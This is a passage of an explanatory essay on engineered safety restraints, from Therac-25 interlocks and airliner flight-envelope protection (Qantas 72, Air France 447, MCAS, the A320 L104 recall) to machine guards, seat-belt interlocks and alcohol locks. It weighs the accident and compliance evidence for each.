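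This claim also did harm. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that, because of the promised improvement, the hospital had not believed the machine caused its first patient's burns. AECL sent the hospital two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the Hamilton accident. After the first Tyler accident, an engineer again said that the machine could not overdose a patient and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital had the wiring checked, found no fault and resumed treatment on 7 April 1986. The second patient received an overdose four days later.

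Others had already proposed a better remedy, a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended one in September 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. AECL did not install it. The regulator also wanted a full reset after any fault in the dose rate, but AECL only cut the number of restarts from five to three. The clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. It was redundant in the engineering sense of backing up other protections, and the machine needed more such backups.

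### Putting the interlocks back

After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter mentioned neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a proper plan. AECL was still revising the plan when another accident happened at Yakima in January 1987. An AECL manager said the changes planned but not yet installed would have prevented it.

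In February 1987, the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. The final plan corrected both known faults but did not depend on those corrections. It added the independent turntable sensor and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Further interlocks kept the beam off when the turntable was in the mirror position and confirmed that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. After any interruption involving the dose, the operator now had to re-enter all the settings.

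A second safety analysis handled software more cautiously. The analysts assumed that if a program error started an accident, the rest of the program would do nothing to stop it, in effect treating all software faults as one common cause. They still gave every kind of software error the same failure rate, which Leveson and Turner compare to using one rate for every possible failure of a car. An outside consultant who read the code found no errors in the parts that spread the beam and selected its energy, but they were too complex for him to be confident in them. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions.

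Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software, including in aircraft and nuclear plants. She argues that software is not safe or unsafe in itself, because the same code can be harmless in one machine and lethal in another. She also considers the Therac-25 unusual, because most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. In those cases the program does what its designers specified, but they overlooked some situation, so checking the code for mistakes does not help.

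Leveson particularly criticises calculated probabilities. She writes that in every software accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used such a calculation to argue that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning, but accident investigators rarely see the calculations that turned out to be right. She prefers the model of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bans calculated probabilities and accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that were certified under it. The programme also tightened design and inspection, so that ban alone cannot explain its record.

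### Radiotherapy's restraints today

Clinics now use several layers of checking. *General Aspects of Identification, Prevention, and Protection From Medical Errors*, a review of radiotherapy safety, describes separate checks by doctors, physicists and therapists, along with software that blocks the next step until someone resolves a discrepancy. Software is still a restraint, but people also check the treatment independently of it. The review puts the chance of a serious reportable error below 0.2 per cent per course of treatment when clinics follow the protocols.

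British figures are consistent with that. The UK Health Security Agency's *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report* gives 0.9 reportable radiation incidents per 1,000 prescriptions for 2022 and 2023. For 2024 and 2025, the agency's *Safer Radiotherapy* counts 25,831 errors and near misses of all kinds, about 6.4 per 1,000 attendances. Some 97 per cent were of low severity or caught in time. The share serious enough to require reporting by law rose from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent.

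That rise may not mean that treatment has become more dangerous. Clinics submit these reports voluntarily, so a clinic that looks harder for mistakes will appear to make more of them. The totals also combine human errors with equipment faults, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for interlocks. They do include many of the errors that restraints and staff stopped. AECL had no system for collecting such errors, and nobody counted the fuses that Borger's students blew in Chicago as near misses.

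## Airliners that overrule their pilots

In most new airliners, as in the Therac-25, software both controls the machine and checks that it is safe. But the airliners' software runs on several computers that check one another, and its record is far better. When a pilot moves the stick or control column, sensors turn the movement into an electrical signal, and the computers work out how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Engineers call this fly-by-wire. Because every command passes through a computer, the software can move those surfaces less than the pilot asked.

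Designers use flight envelope protection to keep an aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact. Airbus (2023) compares this protection to a car's anti-lock brakes, which also limit a driver's command when carrying it out in full would make the car skid.

### Limits on the pilot's commands

The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Raising it increases lift up to a point. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the top of the wing, much of the lift disappears and the aircraft drops. This is a stall. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down, which feels wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

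The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with full protection of this kind. As the wing nears a stall, the stick begins to set the angle of attack directly. Pulling it all the way back gives the highest angle the designers consider safe. Other limits stop the nose from pointing more than 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down. With the flaps and landing gear retracted, a pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), the load that regulations require the structure to bear without lasting damage. If the aircraft flies too fast, the computers raise the nose.

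These protections depend on measurements. Small vanes on the fuselage line up with the airflow and give the angle of attack. Forward-facing tubes called pitot probes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which gives the airspeed. Airbus aircraft normally carry three sets, and the computers go by the majority. When too few good readings remain, the software switches from "normal law" to "alternate law", which removes most of the protections and leaves more to the pilots. An aircraft has no safe state to switch to in mid-air, so the designers had to choose between a restraint with doubtful data and no restraint, and they judged the first more dangerous.

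### Fewer losses of control

Loss of control in flight caused 32 per cent of fatal accidents to large jets between 2005 and 2025, more than any other category, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). *A Statistical Analysis* also contains the strongest evidence that envelope protection works. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, of which the third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, brought fly-by-wire and envelope protection. The fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower than the third's.

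In the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets had about 0.06 such accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had none. Fourth-generation jets made well over 100 million flights in that decade and would have had at least six of these accidents at the third-generation rate, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the protection. Airbus also credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture for the long decline in accidents. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer on average, and the airlines that can afford them may also train their pilots better. Terrain warning systems, which greatly reduced crashes into hillsides, cannot explain the gap because both generations have them.

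Fourth-generation airliners have a 60 per cent lower rate of accidents in which the aircraft runs off the runway than third-generation ones. Envelope protection has little to do with staying on a runway, so this drop probably reflects general improvements. If those improvements had also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60 per cent, envelope protection would still have to account for a drop of about three quarters in the remaining accidents. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the protection made a large difference.

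The comparison also depends on how Airbus counts accidents. Its definition of loss of control excludes accidents caused mainly by the failure of an aircraft system, so a crash caused by faulty protection could fall into another category. The Boeing 737 MAX counts as third-generation. Airbus also left out the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The rate of fatal accidents of all kinds avoids the problem with the definition, and the fourth generation still does better on it, with 0.04 per million flights against 0.14.

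### False data on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising normally at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending out false values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angles of attack by pitching the aircraft down, though it was nowhere near a stall, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

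FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker command followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that injuries were much more common and more severe among them. The captain reported that he pulled back on his stick at once but that nothing seemed to happen at first.

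The computers had a filter for this kind of error. When one angle-of-attack reading jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it. On Qantas 72, they accepted a reading of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2. The investigators knew of no other case in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and the similar A340s. Like the faults in the Therac-25, the flaw depended on timing that ordinary testing was unlikely to reproduce. The investigators never established what set off the spikes. A high-energy particle striking a chip was one possibility, but they had too little evidence to confirm it.

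Airbus redesigned the filter, and the investigators said people could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. In November 2014, however, false angle-of-attack readings caused a dive in a different way. Two of the three vanes on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao froze in similar positions. The computers rejected the third vane, which was correct, because the other two agreed. The protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. Redundancy had made matters worse because a common cause had disabled the majority of the vanes. The crew regained normal control by switching off an air data unit, which forced the aircraft into alternate law. European regulators then made a similar step an emergency procedure, but to use this override a pilot has to know that it exists and which switches to use.

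### Air France 447: protection that withdrew

The opposite failure occurred on 1 June 2009, when Air France flight 447, another A330, crashed in the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing 228 people. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the software switched to alternate law. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the readings were wrong for only about a minute.

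The co-pilot at the controls pulled back on his stick. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, slowed down and stalled. In normal law, the protection would have prevented the stall. The crew never recognised the stall, and the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back until the aircraft hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the software treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was deepest in the stall. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed rose and the warning started again.

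The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Years of reliable protection may make this kind of mistake more likely. Airbus (2023) tells crews to pull the stick fully back when they suddenly need to avoid the ground or another aircraft, and to rely on the protection to prevent a stall. But if a stall warning sounds, the protection may no longer be working and they must recover immediately, so a startled pilot has to choose between opposite reactions.

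In December 2014, a similar accident happened without ice. The crew of an AirAsia A320 over the Java Sea were dealing with a recurring rudder fault when someone in the cockpit cut power to both flight augmentation computers, which help control the rudder. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. The co-pilot pulled back, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and all 162 people aboard died.

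Airbus has since developed software that keeps more of the restraints working after a fault. Its *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a limit on how far the nose can rise in alternate law, which had no such limit before. The aircraft can also estimate its speed without pitot probes, using its angle of attack, weight and load. If this estimate fails too, the upgraded autopilot can stay on and hold the aircraft level on a steady heading, which would have been enough for Air France 447.

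These upgrades respond to a common problem. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that the back-up speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet. It also counts an average of one significant upset every two years, although no Airbus has had a fatal loss of control in the past decade. But at the start of 2026, only 20 per cent of A320-family aircraft had the new nose limit, and none of the A330s, the type that crashed in 2009, had it.

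### The 2025 recall

The limit reached the A320 family in L104, a software version for the computers that move the ailerons and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes L104 as a way to reduce the threat of loss of control. L104 also kept the protections working if both flight augmentation computers failed. AirAsia's crew had lost the protections when both computers failed.

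On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 with this software was cruising from Cancún to Newark on autopilot, in smooth air at 35,000 feet, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as one computer took over from another.

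Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) attributed the problem to solar flares, which could disturb the computers when they ran L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft, which envelope protection is meant to prevent.

The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320-family fleet, but fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December, according to Airbus (2025). Industry sources told The National (2025) that reloading the old software took little time for about two thirds of the recalled aircraft, but that hundreds might need new hardware. Going back to L103+ made the aircraft safe from this fault but removed the protections L104 had added.

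The immediate trigger was probably a bit flip, in which a particle from space strikes a chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The particle's origin is less clear. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said that solar radiation had been unremarkable that day and suspected a cosmic ray from a distant exploded star, according to Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*. The particle's source matters less for safety than why one flipped bit could move the elevators.

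Aircraft designers have long expected bit flips. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that they rely mainly on majority voting between computers doing the same calculation. Programs can also keep three copies of critical data. Daniels, who helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, suspects that L104's new functions had too little of either safeguard. He acknowledges that this is a guess. Nobody has publicly established whether the new protections gave the command.

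Airbus's software update extended the protection to more situations, but EASA, the European aviation regulator, says the update also introduced the weakness. In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but lets airlines install other approved versions besides L103+. The directive calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the American investigation has not finished.

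### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes, did less than full envelope protection. Pilots control the MAX's elevators through cables and hydraulics, so it is not a fly-by-wire aircraft in the Airbus sense. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, their casings produce extra lift, which made it too easy to pull the nose up further. US rules require the pull on the control column to get steadily heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing used MCAS to restore the heavier feel by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

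Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and it could tilt the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Slow flight does not produce high loads, so Boeing dropped the load condition. The tail also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

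After these changes, one false angle-of-attack reading was enough to trigger MCAS. The MAX had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A pilot could tilt the tail back with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Each activation could add up to another 2.5 degrees, so the limit on a single command did not limit the total. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard on the column stopped the tail from automatically tilting to push the nose down. Boeing bypassed this for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling.

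Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated falsely, the pilots would recognise a runaway tail within a few seconds, correct it and cut off the tail's electric motor with two switches, as an existing procedure required. It therefore left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had omitted the other alarms a faulty vane would set off at the same time. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

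On 28 October 2018, a vane on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, helped the crew work through the problem. They used the two switches and landed safely. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it until he handed control to the co-pilot, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

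The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after take-off. This crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back with the hand wheel. They switched the motor on again, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

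Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Both views can be true, because the restraint Boeing designed depended partly on the crew's performance. The two crashes occurred in roughly half a million flights, a rate of about four per million, which is almost 30 times Airbus's current figure for third-generation jets.

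Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020 that kept the purpose of MCAS but changed how it worked:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Both vanes; MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Repeated commands | Could act again five seconds after each correction | Acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
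| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than a pilot can counter by pulling the column |
| Pilots | Assumed to respond within seconds to a system they did not know about | Simulator training, new procedures and a working alert when the vanes disagree |

Shutting MCAS off when the vanes disagree is a reasonable choice because European test flights found the MAX stable without it. With the original MCAS, a wrong activation was far more dangerous than having no MCAS at all. European regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing developed one for the MAX 10, and a 2022 US law requires airlines to add it to the other MAX models after regulators certify the MAX 10.

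### Who should have the last word

In normal law, an Airbus pilot cannot exceed the main limits however hard they pull. In Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, the 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

The argument for Boeing's approach is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may have a good reason to break a limit. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A strict limit of 2.5 g might have kept the crew from recovering in time. Defenders of strict limits can reply that envelope protection would probably have prevented the dive.

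Supporters of strict limits argue that startled pilots often do the wrong thing, as on Air France 447, and that nobody can find the edge of a stall by feel in an emergency. With a strict limit, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get as much lift as the wing can safely produce. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the captain did this just before landing on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. The NTSB credited the protection with preventing a stall. It also found that the software had reduced his final nose-up command, so the aircraft may have hit the water harder than it needed to.

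The 91 per cent reduction in accident rates is evidence for envelope protection in general, but it does not show whether strict limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus's fourth generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, as well as its own aircraft.

False data can defeat either approach, and the value of an override then depends on how much time the pilot has. The Lufthansa crew had several minutes to work out what was wrong, and softer limits would probably have let them hold the nose up without having to find the right switches. On Qantas 72, the first command lasted less than two seconds, too short for any pilot to diagnose it. Preventing the injuries on that flight would have taken better checks on the data or more passengers wearing seat belts.

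## Machine guards, seat-belt interlocks and alcohol locks that people remove or refuse

Airline pilots seldom switch off envelope protection, because it rarely gets in their way. Guards on machine tools, cars that would not start unless the driver was belted, and breath testers wired to the ignition all worked roughly as their designers intended. But many of the factory workers and drivers who had to use them disabled them, avoided them or persuaded politicians to drop them.

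### Guards on factory machines

An interlocked guard is a door or cover over the dangerous part of a machine, with a switch that detects whether it is closed. As with a microwave oven, the machine will not run while the door is open. Some machines take many seconds to stop, so their guards also have a lock that holds the door shut until the moving parts have stopped. Other devices work without a barrier, such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when a hand breaks one of its beams.

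In 2004, researchers for Germany's accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now called DGUV, asked 940 people how often protective devices on machines in metalworking firms were tampered with. About two thirds of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists. The average estimate across all respondents was almost 37 per cent of devices. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14 per cent permanently out of action and 23 per cent temporarily. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower figure of just under a third. These figures are impressions, not counts, and could not be checked against accident records because the records did not list tampering as a cause.

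The researchers also examined 202 cases that inspectors had discovered or staff had pointed out. Fifty-eight per cent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery was not the explanation. About a quarter of the operators said that tampering made the work faster, and others wanted a better view of the tool. In more than 9 per cent of cases, the work could not go ahead without tampering. Where people had tampered to set a machine up or to run it automatically, some 30 to 40 per cent of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. On such a machine, a worker who had to watch the tool cut to adjust it could either tamper with the guard or leave the job undone.

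When workers disabled a guard for one task, they left it disabled afterwards in 69 per cent of cases, although restoring it was usually quick. Inspectors rated the danger at 4.2 on a six-point scale, while operators rated it at 2.5. DGUV attributes the gap to experience, because a worker who has done something a thousand times without injury concludes that nothing ever happens. People on the railway at Lac-Mégantic had drawn the same conclusion about their hand brakes. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but tampering may not have caused them all, and the study had no machines with intact guards for comparison.

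Almost 60 per cent of the firms concerned tolerated the operators' tampering, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer that it was possible.

DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a newer survey, which 839 people answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27 per cent of machines had a disabled device, 10 per cent of them permanently. This is a share of machines in all industries, whereas the older figure is a share of devices in metalworking. A machine counts if any of its devices is disabled, so the share of machines should normally be higher than the share of devices. Yet the newer figure is lower, which suggests an improvement, and 57 per cent of respondents thought that tampering had declined over the previous decade. However, the estimate for wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier sample, was almost 30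 per cent. The insurers also recruited respondents partly through trade fairs and social media, so some of the difference between the surveys may come from who chose to answer.

Managers' attitudes seem to have a large effect on tampering. At firms where a manager had knowingly tolerated it at least once, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had been tampered with, compared with 23 per cent at other firms. These firms were also twice as likely to have had an accident caused by tampering. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate that tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

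European rules have long required guards that are hard to bypass, but this doesn't remove workers' reasons for bypassing them. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) argued that reducing the incentive was the key to the problem. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocked guards, took up this approach in 2013. Designers following it check each task people do on a machine for motives to defeat the guard, and remove those motives where they can before making the guard harder to defeat. A common solution is a setup mode in which the machine runs with the guard open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. This is less safe than a closed guard, but much safer than a guard whose interlock no longer works.

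These modes are meant for tasks that often prompt tampering. In the newer survey, 63 per cent of respondents named fault-finding as a main occasion for tampering, and 52 per cent named setting up. People also disable devices less often when the devices don't get in their way. About 45 per cent of respondents said that people often or constantly disabled movable guards, but only 15 per cent said so of light curtains, two-hand controls and similar devices.

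### The car that would not start

From 1968, new American cars had to have lap and shoulder belts in front, but few people wore them. In 1968 to 1971 models, 1 to 6 per cent of drivers wore both belts and another 9 to 16 per cent wore only the lap belt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, wanted airbags, which would work without anyone's cooperation. While airbags were delayed, it required a warning buzzer and light, and then, from August 1973, an interlock. A 1974 model would start only if the driver and any front passenger had sat down and fastened their belts.

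The agency had done little to find out how people would react to the interlock. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the only study the agency had funded used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars without a reminder, about 50 per cent with a buzzer and 56 per cent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect whichever system they had if it were in their own car.

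On the road, the interlock did much better than the buzzer at first. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, sent observers to street corners in 19 cities. In February 1974, 64 per cent of people in the front of 1974 models wore both lap and shoulder belts. By June 1975, after many owners had disabled the system, only 35 per cent did. The figure for 1973 models stayed near 3 per cent, but the newer cars also had a more convenient belt that joined the two parts. Counting anyone who wore at least a lap belt gives a fairer comparison:

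| Cars | Period | Wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 models, with buzzer and light | February–December 1974 | 28% |
| 1974 models, with interlock | February–December 1974 | 67% |
| 1973 models | June 1975 | 20% |
| 1974 models, many with the interlock disabled | June 1975 | 43% |
| All cars, as the first state passed a belt law | 1984 | 14% |
| All cars | 1992 | 62% |
| All cars | 2002 | 75% |

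Even in 1975, people in the interlock cars were twice as likely to wear a belt as people in cars a year older. Some of this difference lasted. Automotive Fleet reports a later survey in which 29 per cent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21 per cent in 1976 models, although belt use was normally higher in newer cars.

Many drivers hated the interlock. They could not idle the engine or move the car up the driveway without buckling up, and a heavy bag or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Congress received many complaints, and in October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, it barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The agency required a brief light and chime instead. When researchers tested the light and chime in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers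 wore both belts, compared with 12.8 per cent with no reminder.

Laws eventually raised belt use. New York made belts compulsory in 1984, and nearly every other state followed. By 2002, use averaged 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69 per cent in the others. In recent years the national figure has been about 91 per cent. A rule enforced by police succeeded where an interlock had failed, even though official rankings put engineered restraints above rules and training. The comparison is imperfect, however. The Transportation Research Board notes that by the 1990s belts were more comfortable and their benefits better known, so an interlock might have met less resistance then than it did in 1974.

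### Alcohol locks for convicted drivers

An alcohol lock is a breath tester connected to a car's ignition. The driver blows into it, and the engine will not start if the estimated blood alcohol is above a set limit, often 0.02 grams per 100 millilitres. The device prompts the driver for further samples during the trip and records the results. Courts and licensing agencies mostly impose it on people convicted of drink-driving, who usually pay for it themselves.

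The best evidence comes from Maryland, where researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,400 repeat offenders to either a one-year alcohol lock requirement or the usual supervision. *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov, 2026) reports that 2.4 per cent of the lock group committed another drink-driving offence in the first year, compared with 6.7 per cent of the others, a reduction of 64 per cent. In the second year, when most of the locks had come off, 3.5 per cent of the remaining lock group offended, compared with 2.6 per cent of the others. Over both years, the lock group's rate was still lower, at 5.9 per cent compared with 9.1 per cent.

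*Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a Cochrane review of this trial and ten less rigorous ones, found no evidence of a benefit after the locks were removed. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) added four later studies. In the typical non-randomised study from the Cochrane review, re-arrests were 75 per cent lower while the lock was fitted and only 7 per cent lower afterwards. Drivers who accept a lock tend to be older and better off than those who don't, which could make the locks look more effective than they are. But these drivers' re-arrest rate rose sharply after the lock was removed, so the lock itself probably caused most of the reduction.

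Locks may have a lasting effect if drivers get more support or must use them for longer. A second Maryland trial randomly assigned 1,927 drivers to a two-year lock requirement or the usual penalties. In the two years after the requirement ended, the lock group's risk of another drink-driving offence was still 26 per cent lower. Florida sends drivers to treatment if the lock repeatedly stops them from starting the car. *Ignition Interlock Devices for all DUI Offenders* (2025), an advocacy group's summary, reports that this policy reduced repeat offences by 32 per cent after the locks were removed.

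The larger problem is getting the locks into cars. Elder and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of eligible offenders generally joined lock programmes. Many preferred a suspended licence, and a good number of them drove anyway. Where a lock is compulsory, about half of offenders still avoid it, often by saying they have no car. In Santa Fe, New Mexico, compliance reached nearly 75 per cent when courts put people who refused a lock under house arrest, compared with about 50 per cent across the state.

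In 2019, California tightened lock requirements in 54 counties and relaxed them in the four that had run a stricter pilot scheme. Hedin and colleagues compared the two groups of counties before and after the change, and estimated that fitting a lock within two years of an arrest reduced new drink-driving arrests by 17 per cent and alcohol-related crashes by 25 per cent. The effect on arrests is far smaller than the 64 per cent reduction in Maryland, perhaps partly because the estimate includes time when no lock was on the car.

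Comparisons between states look more impressive. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review article, cites one study that linked compulsory locks for all convicted drivers to 15 per cent fewer alcohol-related deaths, and another that linked them to 26 per cent fewer drivers over the limit in fatal crashes. A rough calculation suggests that the locks cannot account for all of this. By Elder and colleagues' figures, at most 40 per cent of drinking drivers who die in crashes have a previous offence. If half of those had a lock and it prevented 64 per cent of their crashes, deaths among drinking drivers would fall by about 13 per cent. This estimate is generous, because many of the offences are old and the locks would have been removed long before the fatal crash. States that pass such laws may also police drink-driving more strictly.

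### Restraints for every driver

In November 2021, Congress went much further and told NHTSA to require all new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. It would have to work passively, without drivers blowing into a tube. The agency was due to issue a rule by November 2024. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical opinion column, reported in October 2026 that the agency still had not issued one.

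Accuracy is a central difficulty for alcohol detection. NHTSA has warned that a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could still make millions of mistakes a year. At that error rate, a sober driver who starts the car three times a day would be wrongly refused about once a year. Convicted drivers may have to accept this as part of a sentence, but in 1974 the public rejected an interlock that only required them to fasten a belt.

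The rule already faces resistance. In 2023, the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against cutting off its funding. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and Consumer Reports published *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* in response to a wave of social-media posts about it.

The European Union's requirements are less strict. A 2019 regulation requires new cars to be built so that an alcohol lock can be installed, according to *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, but most owners do not have to install one. The same regulation has made speed assistance compulsory in every new car since July 2024. The system detects the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and responds to speeding with a warning sound, a vibration, a push back from the accelerator or a gentle reduction in speed. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder,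 or switch it off until the car is next started.

A misread sign may therefore annoy the driver, but the car remains usable, which makes a backlash like that of 1974 less likely. However, people who want to speed can still do so, and they are the drivers for whom the system matters most. Seat belts had the same problem. When three quarters of Americans in front seats wore belts, nearly 60 per cent of drivers in high-speed fatal crashes were not wearing them.

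### Whether restraints encourage risk-taking

Some critics think restraints achieve little even when people leave them switched on, because people who feel safer take more risks, a theory known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had protected people inside cars but made drivers more reckless, and that the extra pedestrian deaths had cancelled out the gain.

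An experiment with taxis in Munich in the 1980s provided more direct support. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes and others of the same model did not. Over three years, the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers rode as passengers without knowing which brakes a taxi had, and they judged that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. Anti-lock brakes let drivers go faster and brake later, so drivers gain something by relying on them. Railways similarly used Westinghouse's brake to run heavier and faster trains.

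A seat belt offers no such reward, and the evidence for compensation is weaker there. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that as state laws increased belt use, deaths among people in cars fell, with no clear rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The size of the benefit also makes full compensation unlikely. Belts reduce the risk of death for front-seat occupants by about 45 per cent. To cancel that out, belted drivers would have to have potentially fatal crashes about 80 per cent more often (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8).

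The theory also assumes that people notice how much danger they are in. But more than 80 per cent of the German machine operators did not feel unsafe at a machine with a disabled guard, so there is little reason to think they were taking extra care to make up for it.

Drivers with alcohol locks crash more often than drivers whose licences are suspended. Elder and colleagues attribute the extra crashes, which can look like risk compensation, to extra driving, since a lock lets people drive legally. In Quebec, first offenders with locks had more than three times as many crashes of all kinds, but they had no more single-vehicle crashes at night, the type most often due to drink. In California, drivers in the lock programme were 84 per cent more likely to crash than the comparison group, but their crash rate was similar to that of the state's drivers in general.

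## Driverless cars that stop when in doubt

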